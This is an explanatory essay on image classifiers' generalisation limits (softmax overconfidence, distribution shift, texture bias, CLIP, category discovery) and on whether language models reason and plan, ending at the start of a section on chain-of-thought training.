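# Beyond classifiers: whether the next AI breakthrough brings general reasoning and planning, and what that changes for safety

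## What a classifier does, and what reasoning and planning add

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "cat", "dog" or "horse" for a photograph. Classifiers were the best-known successes of artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2010s, and many researchers of that decade thought that general reasoning and planning would need a further breakthrough. Much of what they were waiting for has since arrived in language models, which began as predictors of text and now work through mathematics problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. The dispute is now about whether some other design must replace language models. Planning matters for safety because a system that plans also selects the actions, whereas a classifier's wrong label does harm only once somebody acts on it.

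### Sorting inputs into fixed categories

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines a classifier as a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of categories. A programmer can write such a function by hand, with a rule such as "a film review is positive if it contains 'love' without 'don't' in front." Rules like that break easily when the data change, so the usual method is supervised learning, in which people label many examples with the correct category and a learning algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs match the labels.

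For images, the function is usually a neural network, which is made of small computing units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and passes on a single number. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes learning in such networks as function approximation. Training changes the weights a little at a time to bring the network closer to the function that maps photographs to correct labels.

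The last layer of the network produces one score per category. Scores can be of any size, positive or negative, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose that a classifier has the categories cat, dog and horse, and that someone shows it a zebra:

| Category | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
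|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.1 | 1.105 | 4.6% |
| Dog | 1.0 | 2.718 | 11.4% |
| Horse | 3.0 | 20.086 | 84.0% |
| Sum | | 23.909 | 100% |

The output is "horse", with about 84% confidence. The calculation is correct, but it relies on what *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) describes as the closed-world assumption, that every input belongs to one of the K categories. The probabilities for cat, dog and horse must sum to one, which leaves no share for "none of these". Softmax also ignores the overall level of the scores. If every score were ten lower, as if the network had found hardly any evidence for any of the animals, the probability of "horse" would still be about 84%.

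*Recognition Awareness* (2021) interprets a softmax output as a probability that assumes the input belongs to a known category, so the 84% means that if this animal is a cat, a dog or a horse, it is a horse with probability 0.84. For a zebra, that assumption is false and the number gives no information about the animal. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) warns of such overconfident errors on new categories. Researchers use the term open-set recognition for the harder task of sorting the known categories while flagging everything else.

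Training alone does not fix this. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss would be 0.17 if the photograph showed a horse and 3.1 if it showed a cat. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Because no training example is labelled "zebra", training never penalises the classifier for confidently labelling a zebra "horse".

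### From a road sign to a journey

A classifier takes one input and returns one label. Given a photo of a road sign from a car's camera, for example, it might return "road closed". A driver who wants to reach the next town still has to work out another route.

Reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps, each of which builds on earlier ones. Suppose the driver of a small van, heading for a town, sees a sign saying that the road is closed. The road leads to the north bridge, so the driver cannot reach the town that way. The only other crossing is the south bridge, which bars heavy lorries, but the van is small, so it can cross there. The sign does not state this conclusion, and the driver could not have reached it without the earlier steps. This definition describes what a system does and leaves open whether the system understands anything. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial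 Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) points out that people often disagree over the word "understands" because they start from different criteria, not because they have seen different evidence.

Planning means choosing actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. For example, a driver might choose between a motorway that should take twenty minutes but often jams and a lane that reliably takes twenty-five. The advantage, as Erden describes it, is that a system with a model of its surroundings can settle on good behaviour without trying the alternatives out in the world. Reasoning and planning overlap, but either can occur without the other. Working out someone's age from two dates takes reasoning but involves no action, and a navigation program can compare ten thousand routes without anything that resembles an argument.

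To compare consequences, a planner must be able to predict them. A world model is a system's internal means of predicting what happens next, including after its own actions. The driver's world model could be a mental map with travel times. According to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of the subject, AI researchers usually trace the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of outside reality and of its own possible actions. The survey also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that the term has become so broad that it can mean everything current AI lacks.

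A route-finding experiment from 2024, which 蒋 also recounts, helps illustrate what a world model is. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys. It produced sensible routes from one place to another, but did badly when the researchers required a detour. Good directions are therefore weak evidence that a system has a good map, because it can reproduce the usual turns without having learned where an unusual one leads. The experiment shows this for one model with one kind of training data. Whether large general-purpose networks contain partial world models is still disputed, as Nguyen notes, and the main cases are networks that play board games or generate video.

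An agent is a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal and adjusts to the results. A driver who finds a lane flooded, turns back and takes the motorway instead is an agent. Some writers require more. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and is the best-known advocate of world models, cannot imagine calling a system an agent if it can't predict the consequences of its actions. Engineers who work with language models tend to require less, and many products now sold as agents would meet their definition whether or not they met LeCun's.

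### How language models work

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026 draft), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to other words.

Nearly all the large models use the transformer, a type of network that researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation and soon put to many other uses. Its distinctive part, attention, lets the network draw on other tokens in the text when it processes each token. For example, a verb can affect how the network represents the verb's object several words away. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account, explains that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length.

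Developers first pretrain the model to predict each successive token in billions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights after every error. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the token that comes next. Predicting it can require knowledge, such as some arithmetic to continue "The square root of 4 is" or a fact about literature to complete "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is". Developers then train the model to answer questions, using instructions paired with good responses. Before that stage, a model prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might continue with a similar request about gravity.

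Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use it to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. This is one way models have learned to write out a chain of thought, the intermediate text before an answer.

### Why "only a classifier" settles little

The final layer of a language model is a softmax. The model has one category for each token in its vocabulary, often a hundred thousand or so, compared with three in the animal classifier, and pretraining uses the same cross-entropy loss. Jurafsky and Martin describe next-word prediction as classification, with the text so far as the input and each word as a class, so a sceptic who calls a language model "only a classifier" is correct about a single step.

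A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a method that course notes from Calvin University describe as "just classification, repeated". The network turns the prompt into tokens and the tokens into lists of numbers, passes these through its layers, and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding program picks one token, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this until the network produces a token that marks the end of the response. The example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and gives "the" a probability of 0.77 after "So long and thanks for all", so the probability of "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

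Choosing tokens repeatedly lets a classifier produce replies that nobody could have listed in advance. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10 to the power of 50 possible ten-token replies, far too many to illustrate with labelled examples. Each output also becomes part of the next input, so later steps can use intermediate results, much as a person uses working written on paper. Classification itself becomes a special case of predicting the next word. Jurafsky and Martin give a model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. This is called zero-shot classification because the system had no labelled examples of the categories.

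A model can also act through the same loop. Developers add commands such as "search" to the model's possible outputs. The harness, which is the software that gives a model memory, tools and instructions, runs each command and adds the result to the text. In one published example, a model was asked which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was made for. The model searched for the remote and found that the program was Front Row. A search for "Front Row" failed, so it searched for "Front Row (software)" from the list of near matches, and then answered that the keyboard's function keys can control the program. Every step was a classification over tokens, and the whole sequence meets the definition of an agent.

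*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) shows that a language model in such a loop can in principle compute anything that any computer can, given enough steps. The paper first shows that a system of 2,027 simple text-rewriting rules can imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. It then gives a single prompt under which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, always taking its most probable token, applied every rule correctly. So if any computer can reason, calling a language model a classifier does not show that it can't reason when run in a loop.

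The result is easy to overstate, though. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) extends it to untrained networks with random weights, which can't usefully answer questions. Universality rules out one kind of proof that language models must fail, but it gives no reason to expect a particular model to write the right steps for a particular problem, so we still have to test for that.

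### Two meanings of "the next breakthrough"

An AI paradigm is the basic recipe developers use to build the leading systems. Nguyen traces a succession of paradigms: symbolic AI, which manipulated explicit representations by formal rules; classical statistical learning, which used compact models that mathematicians could analyse; and deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. In the 2010s, deep learning became known for its performance on tasks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to compare image classifiers. In language research too, the dominant method until 2019 was to label data for each problem and train a classifier on it, according to Jurafsky and Martin.

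In 2019, "the next breakthrough" meant whatever would follow classifiers. That year Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, gave a keynote titled "From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning". In psychology, System 1 is fast, intuitive judgement and System 2 is slow, deliberate thought. The same year, researchers found that a language model could answer a typed question by continuing the text, so they didn't have to train a new classifier.

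By 2026, "the next AI breakthrough" usually refers to whatever will follow language models. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October that the breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, not from language models, as IT之家 reported in *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*. He granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. As evidence of a gap, he said that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself anywhere and in all conditions. *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?* (Triggs, 2026) is organised around the same contrast between a model that learns from language and one that learns from the world.

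This change of meaning makes old forecasts easy to misread. Someone who said in 2018 that reasoning would need a breakthrough may have been right, if language models were that breakthrough, but they weren't saying whether language models would need a successor. LeCun's remarks reflect part of the change. In 2024 he said that AI systems could not plan or reason well, while his complaint in Seoul was about the physical world.

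Not everyone who thinks current systems are missing something agrees with LeCun about timing. In the interview behind Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said he now expects a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain within two to three years. Yet he has also named substantial gaps in current models, which do not keep learning from experience after training, lose track of information over long tasks, and still make elementary mistakes in logic, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

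## How far classifiers generalise beyond what they were taught

A system generalises when what it learned from one set of examples also works on others. For classifiers, this can mean four different things, some much harder than others. The four are easier to tell apart using the example of the classifier of cats, dogs and horses that labelled a zebra "horse".

| Demand | Correct response to a zebra | What people supply |
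|---|---|---|
| Recognise a known category in new pictures | "Zebra", whether on grass or on a beach | Labelled photographs of zebras |
| Reject an unknown category | "None of these" | Labelled photographs of other animals |
| Name a category without labelled examples | "Zebra" | The word "zebra", or a description |
| Discover a category | A separate group for the zebras | Labelled photographs of other animals, and unlabelled ones that include zebras |

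Data can shift in different ways, so a system can meet one of these demands and fail another. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. In covariate shift, the pictures change but the rule for labelling them does not, as when a classifier trained on dogs on grass is given a dog in a raincoat. In semantic shift, the right answers change, for example because a new category appears, as when a classifier trained only on dogs and cats is given a fox.

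### Known categories in new pictures

The mildest test uses new photographs from the same source. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the procedure used to create ImageNet. They took candidate images from the photo site Flickr, uploaded in about the same years as the originals. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given category. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency, and the researchers chose 10,000 new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old test set. They did something similar for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories.

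Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, and the best ImageNet model went from 83% to 72%. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. This suggests that the drop did not come from researchers tuning their models to the old test images over a decade, since the newest models should then have lost the most. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was close to 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a ten-point lead on the old test became a lead of about eleven on the new one.

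The choice of images mattered much more. When Recht and colleagues used only the images that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set, but with the frequency-matched images it was 11.8 points lower. Both sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool.

Much of the ImageNet drop then turned out to be a statistical artefact. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, pointed out that ten or so workers give only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency. Raw Flickr candidates mostly have lower selection frequencies than the images that made it into ImageNet. When a candidate and an ImageNet image both score 75%, the candidate's true frequency is therefore probably lower than 75% and the ImageNet image's higher, so matching scores pairs harder new images with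 easier old ones. When 40 workers judged each image, the old ones averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. This suggests that ImageNet classifiers generalise to new ImageNet-style photographs with a modest loss.

Classifiers lose more accuracy when the new photographs show objects in unusual settings or from unusual angles. Photographs on the web tend to show a chair upright, in a room, from a familiar angle. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes with randomly chosen backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The test set has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those shared categories, models trained on ImageNet showed a 40–45% drop in performance. The unusual backgrounds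 and angles are the most likely cause, because the categories were only slightly harder than the ImageNet average and most objects were centred and in full view.

### Why the accuracies fall on a line

The straight line that Recht and colleagues found also appears in many other tests. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plots the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. For 219 ImageNet models, a straight line on suitably rescaled axes accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the new test set. For satellite photographs from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Training for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved a model along the line. On CIFAR-10, even nearest-neighbour methods, which look up similar training images, lay on the same line as neural networks.

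Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how this could happen. Give every image a difficulty and every classifier a skill s, and suppose that the chance of a correct label depends only on the gap between them. Specifically, let the chance be Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the share of a normal distribution below a point. If the difficulties in a test set have mean μ and variance σ², a classifier's accuracy on it works out as

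Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying the inverse of Φ to a classifier's accuracy gives a linear function of its skill, s. This holds for both the old test and the new one, so the two accuracies, rescaled this way, are also linearly related. Suppose difficulty has variance 1 on both tests, but its mean rises from 0 on the old test to 0.5 on the new one. The accuracy of a classifier of skill 1 falls from 76% to 64%, and that of a classifier of skill 2 falls from 92% to 86%. The better classifier loses less, as happened in the experiment. The researchers presented this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

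Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, found that a weaker model rarely gets an image right when a stronger one gets it wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this happened on fewer than 9% of images for every pair and on fewer than 5% for about three-quarters of the pairs. They proved that when this is rare, the models' accuracies before and after a distribution shift must lie close to a line, unless the shift is large.

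An example from their paper shows why the size of the shift matters. Three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on a test, and each correctly classifies every image that the weaker ones do. Suppose that on a new test, all three classify half the images correctly, only the better two classify another 40% correctly, and all three get the rest wrong. The scores become 50%, 90% and 90%, which are nowhere near a straight line when plotted against the old ones.

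The line therefore partly reflects how similar the models are. After years of progress, classifiers labelled more images correctly, but the ranking of images from easiest to hardest had stayed largely the same. A classifier that generalised in a new way would sit above the line.

The linear trend between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data also fails in some cases that matter in practice. Miller and colleagues trained models to spot tumours in slides of breast tissue, then tested them on slides from a hospital outside the training data, where the staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on the new one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that the trend can even reverse when the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features, so that models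 that do better on familiar data do worse on new data. A hospital can't tell from a model's ordinary test score alone whether the trend holds for its own data.

### Shortcuts such as texture and background

These failures occur partly because classifiers learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not what makes it correct. If nearly every photograph of a cow shows grass, a classifier can score well by detecting grass. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image texture, backgrounds, rare words in text and clinical cues in medical data among the shortcuts researchers have found. A classifier that relies on shortcuts can have high average accuracy but unacceptably low accuracy on a subgroup, such as cows on beaches.

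The best-known experiment on shortcuts tested whether image classifiers rely more on shape or texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and classifiers 1,280 software-generated images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape's category 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose the texture's category 77.9% of the time.

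ImageNet seems to let networks classify images by texture rather than shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to reveal an object's outline, had the correct category among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet images. To test whether the training data caused the reliance on texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images relied on shape 81% of the time. The network's design had not changed, so the texture bias must have come largely from the data.

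Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. The software had spread the second object's texture over the background as well as the first object, which gave the networks more of it to detect. The people had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape. A forced choice between two cues also doesn't measure how much a classifier needs either one.

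Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. An older-style ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. It kept only 28% with a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. People kept 76% with the finer grid, and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%.

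The researchers mostly chose images that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence, which weakens the comparison, but it still tests dependence better than the elephant-skinned cat does. Older networks relied on small local shapes much more than people do, which suggests that the difference was real but "texture" was the wrong name for it. Better training removes much of this difference, and the models closest to people had learned from images together with text. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports that guidance from language moves image classifiers from texture toward shape, although its test again forces a choice between the two.

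### Rejecting unknown categories

Open-set recognition adds pictures with no correct label on the list, which none of the tests so far included. Out-of-distribution detection is the related task of deciding only whether an input differs from the training data. The simplest method for either is to have the program return "unknown" when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold.

A stricter threshold rejects more zebras but also more horses. The usual summary of this trade-off is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Suppose three known images score 9, 8 and 6, and two unknown ones score 7 and 3. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. Another common measure is the share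 of unknown images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of known images pass. If that share is 20%, one unknown animal in five still gets a wrong label.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that a classifier's ability to reject unknown categories is closely correlated with its accuracy on known ones. Researchers had already proposed many specialised methods for rejecting unknowns, but a standard classifier roughly matched the best of them when it was trained more carefully and rejected inputs whose highest raw score fell below a threshold. A plausible reason is that a network that separates the known categories well has richer features, so an unfamiliar object can differ from the known ones in more ways.

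Later work has improved on plain thresholds. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) examines the last layer of the network, which scores each category by multiplying each feature of an image by a weight and adding up the results. Many of the weights are close to zero, because a feature that helps to identify fish may be useless for chairs. An unknown object can be unusual in the features that have these low weights, and the sum discards that evidence. The method therefore compares the image with the average for the winning category, using the features both before and after the weighting. For one ImageNet category, the raw scores of known and unknown images were close, averaging 8.96 and 8.14, while their COSTARR scores averaged 0.65 and 0.37.

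The paper warns against comparing methods by AUROC. Instead, it sets each threshold in advance on separate images, as an engineer would have to before deploying a system, and then measures overall accuracy on known and unknown images together. The results below use ImageNet for the known categories and NINCO, a collection designed to exclude ImageNet categories, for the unknown ones.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H, a newer network |
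|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score | 0.641 | 0.723 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.675 | 0.744 |
| PostMax (earlier leading method) | 0.623 | 0.758 |
| COSTARR | 0.693 | 0.788 |

A threshold on the raw score did worse than a softmax threshold on both networks, even though softmax ignores the overall level of the scores. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. With a softmax threshold, moving to the newer network added 0.069, while switching from that threshold to COSTARR added 0.018 on the old network and 0.044 on the new one. This fits what Vaze and colleagues found, though the measure also rewards correct labels for known images, which favours a more accurate network. Even the best combination got about one answer in five wrong.

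Older results need some caution because many of the test images labelled "unknown" belonged to categories the classifiers had been taught. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an audit which found that more than 40% of one standard collection, introduced by Vaze and colleagues, overlapped with ImageNet's categories, as did 59.5% of another collection, Places. A classifier that labels such an image correctly and with high confidence is marked as wrong.

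In real settings, classifiers often face new categories and new conditions at the same time. In *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that make a separate yes-or-no decision for each category and reject an image when every answer is no. Each decision is trained on few positive examples and many varied negative ones, so the boundary ends up close to the positives. A classifier that learned from photographs of dogs may therefore reject a drawing of a dog as unknown.

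Their remedy splits the training data by both style and category, and steers the network toward weights where improving on one part of the data does not worsen performance on another. They report better rejection than earlier methods and competitive accuracy on known categories. The problem they describe shows that a classifier can be too cautious, since one that rejects everything unfamiliar has not generalised either.

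### Naming categories from words

A program can name an animal without having seen labelled photographs of it if somebody describes the animal. In early systems, developers trained detectors for attributes such as "striped", "spotted" and "hooved" on familiar animals, then wrote a table of the attributes of new ones. Suppose the detectors give a photograph probabilities of 0.9 for stripes, 0.1 for spots and 0.8 for hooves. A zebra has stripes and hooves but no spots, so if the detectors are treated as independent, its score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. A giraffe has spots and hooves but no stripes, so its score is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.008. But people have to choose the attributes and fill in the table, and the system can't distinguish two species with the same entries.

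CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) replaced the table with ordinary language. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web, and introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Its two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length.

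CLIP is trained on large batches of images and their captions. It compares every image in a batch with every caption, and training adjusts its image and text encoders to make the matching pairs more similar and all other pairs less similar. This is a kind of classification in which the categories are the captions in the batch, so they change with each batch.

To build a classifier with CLIP, a user writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a zebra", and the text encoder turns each phrase into a vector. CLIP then measures the similarity between the image's vector and each category's vector, divides it by a constant called the temperature, and applies softmax (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025, *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*). These category vectors replace the weights that a conventional classifier learns from labelled photographs.

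Suppose CLIP compares a photo of a zebra with three labels, and the similarities are 0.30 for "zebra", 0.26 for "horse" and 0.20 for "dog". With a temperature of 0.01, softmax gives "zebra" about 98%. If the user leaves "zebra" off the list, softmax gives "horse" 99.8%. CLIP can work with any list of categories, but it divides all the probability among them even when the right answer is missing.

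When a single label is too uncertain, a classifier can return a set of possible labels. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues use labelled examples to set the cut-off for including a label, so that the set contains the correct one, say, 95% of the time on average. This guarantee holds only if new images are statistically interchangeable with the labelled ones, so it does not cover images from an unlisted category or from a camera that makes them look different.

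CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. Its results on shifted images were more surprising. On ObjectNet it scored 72.3%, while a conventional network with the same ImageNet accuracy scored 32.6%. This put CLIP well above the line that relates ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on shifted images for earlier classifiers. But it scored only 88% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where logistic regression, a very simple method, does better from the raw pixels.

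Text can also extend a conventional classifier to new categories. *CAST* (Heyden, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) uses the known categories to fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's weights for a category from CLIP's text vector for it. Given a description of a new animal, the formula produces weights for it without any photographs. Most combinations of classifier and text encoder got 60–80% right when choosing among unseen animals. For one combination, this accuracy was about what two labelled photographs per category would give. Among bird species, which differ in finer details, accuracy was only 22–36%.

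The task gets harder when the test also includes known animals, because classifiers tend to choose the categories they learned from photographs. One older method scored 96.1% on known animals and 3.0% on new ones, while CAST scored 89.6% on known animals and 46.2% on new ones.

Heyden and colleagues can predict where their method will fail. They split the text vector of a new category into a part that combines the vectors of known categories and a remainder that can't be built from them. The formula has learned nothing about the remainder and maps it to zero. Accuracy fell as the remainder grew, both across four benchmarks and across individual animal categories. Dolphins had a small remainder and got nearly the right weights, while blue whales had a large remainder and the largest error. Methods of this kind, at least, can handle a new category to the extent that it is a mixture of known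 ones.

### How much CLIP owes to its training data

CLIP's 400 million training images from the web include many zebras, so calling these results "zero-shot" doesn't mean that the categories were absent from its training data. Critics therefore argue that CLIP generalises less than its scores suggest. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested several explanations for its strong performance on shifted images in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They found that the diversity of the training images was the main cause, and that the captions and the contrastive training contributed little or nothing.

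Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in five training collections and compared the counts with the results of 34 models. Accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same amount each time its number of examples grew tenfold. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds a few points, gaining the same again requires a total of 10,000. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues also cite CLIP's dependence on concept frequency as a reason it often needs adapting to specialised tasks.

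CLIP's performance on handwritten digits fits this account. Radford and colleagues found almost no images resembling MNIST digits in CLIP's training data. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning and mostly avoids it by training on so much data that few inputs are new.

The best evidence that CLIP does more than store near-copies of test images comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They took a large web collection, removed the images most similar to the test images, and trained CLIP again on the rest. Accuracy dropped on some tests but stayed high overall.

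The two findings are compatible. CLIP seems able to recognise a zebra in a picture unlike any in its training data, but only if that data included many zebras. This is generalisation of the first kind in the table, and weaker evidence of the third. CLIP's dependence on its training data also makes older benchmarks hard to interpret. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the standard tests of generalising from one image style to another are probably too easy for models of this size, possibly because the models' pretraining data already included such images.

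### Discovering new categories

Once a classifier has rejected images of zebras as "unknown", they still need to be sorted into categories, a task called category discovery. *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) surveys the field and compares the task to botanists using labelled specimens of known species to sort a new collection, where some plants belong to those species and others to new ones. In the original version of the task, every unlabelled image belongs to a new category. The more realistic version includes both known and new categories.

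Most systems first train a network to turn images into vectors, using the labelled images and often the unlabelled ones too, and then group the vectors. A common grouping method is k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the vectors, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images' vectors, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The output is a set of numbered groups, which a person or a model that connects images with text still has to name.

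K-means requires the number of groups in advance, which nobody knows for a truly new collection. One method estimates this number by temporarily hiding the labels of some known categories, running the grouping with different totals, and picking the total that best recovers the hidden categories while keeping the groups compact. He and colleagues report that only a few methods for wholly new categories address the problem. Most take the number as given, which gives them a lot of information that would be unavailable for a new collection.

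The labelled images also hint at which distinction matters. One could sort a pile of animal photographs by species, by colour or by whether the animal is asleep, but labels for cats and dogs point to species. The original version of the task assumes that the new categories are similar in kind to the known ones, so the system can apply a familiar type of distinction instead of inventing one.

He and colleagues compare methods and conclude that hierarchies of categories and networks pretrained on large collections both help with discovery. Assigning images to groups, estimating the number of groups and handling scenes with several objects all remain difficult. The benefit of pretraining also raises the question about CLIP again, because the network may have seen a category during pretraining even if the labels don't include it.

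### From labels to reasoning

Good classifiers recognise familiar things under many new conditions, and those with broad enough training recognise a great deal. These results do not show whether classifiers reason, because an image benchmark records only the final label, and a network can label a picture "cow" based on the animal's shape or the grass around it. The attribute method comes closest to reasoning, since it infers "zebra" from stripes and hooves, but its designers fixed those steps beforehand and the program follows them for every picture.

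A classifier's failure on a task is also weak evidence about whether it can reason. A person who reasons well may be unable to tell two warblers apart, and CLIP's trouble with handwritten digits seems to reflect too little training on them rather than an inability to reason. A test of reasoning needs problems that require the system to find the intermediate steps itself, and in which a wrong step leads to a wrong answer. Such a test is still open to the flaws that critics found in ImageNet. The questions may have been in the training data, a superficial cue may give away the answer, and a small change in how people select the questions may shift the score by more than years of progress did.

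## Reasoning: from a single answer to worked steps

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it outputs a token. A model with sixty layers uses the same sixty whether it is naming the capital of France or doing a long division. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a model that must answer in its next token can carry out only a limited chain of dependent steps, however long the problem is.

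Suppose five cups stand in a row, each over a ball of a different colour. Someone gives the model a list of a hundred swaps, such as "first and third, second and fifth", and asks where the red ball ends up. To answer immediately, the model has to work out the combined effect of all hundred swaps in one pass. If it can write a chain of thought first, it can record the order of the balls after each swap. Each pass then needs only the latest order and the next swap, so a list ten times as long takes ten times as many easy passes.

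Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested small transformers on a task much like this one in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Shallow networks did badly when they had to answer directly, but did well when they learned to write the intermediate orders. They also proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem a circuit of T logic gates can, roughly because it can write down the output of one gate per step. The proof that such a network can't track the cups through a long enough list in a single pass assumes a standard conjecture about shallow circuits.

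These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do, but training may not find it. The best-known early evidence that worked steps help a trained large model is *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers put eight worked solutions in the prompt before a new school mathematics problem, so that the model would imitate the format. Google's largest PaLM model solved 57% of the problems this way, compared with 18% when the examples gave only answers.

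The model seems to have used the content of the steps, not just the extra passes through its layers that came with writing more text. When Wei and colleagues had it write a row of dots instead of steps, accuracy was about the same as when it answered directly. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. Small models gained nothing from writing steps, because their steps were fluent but made no sense.

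### Training on answers that a program can check

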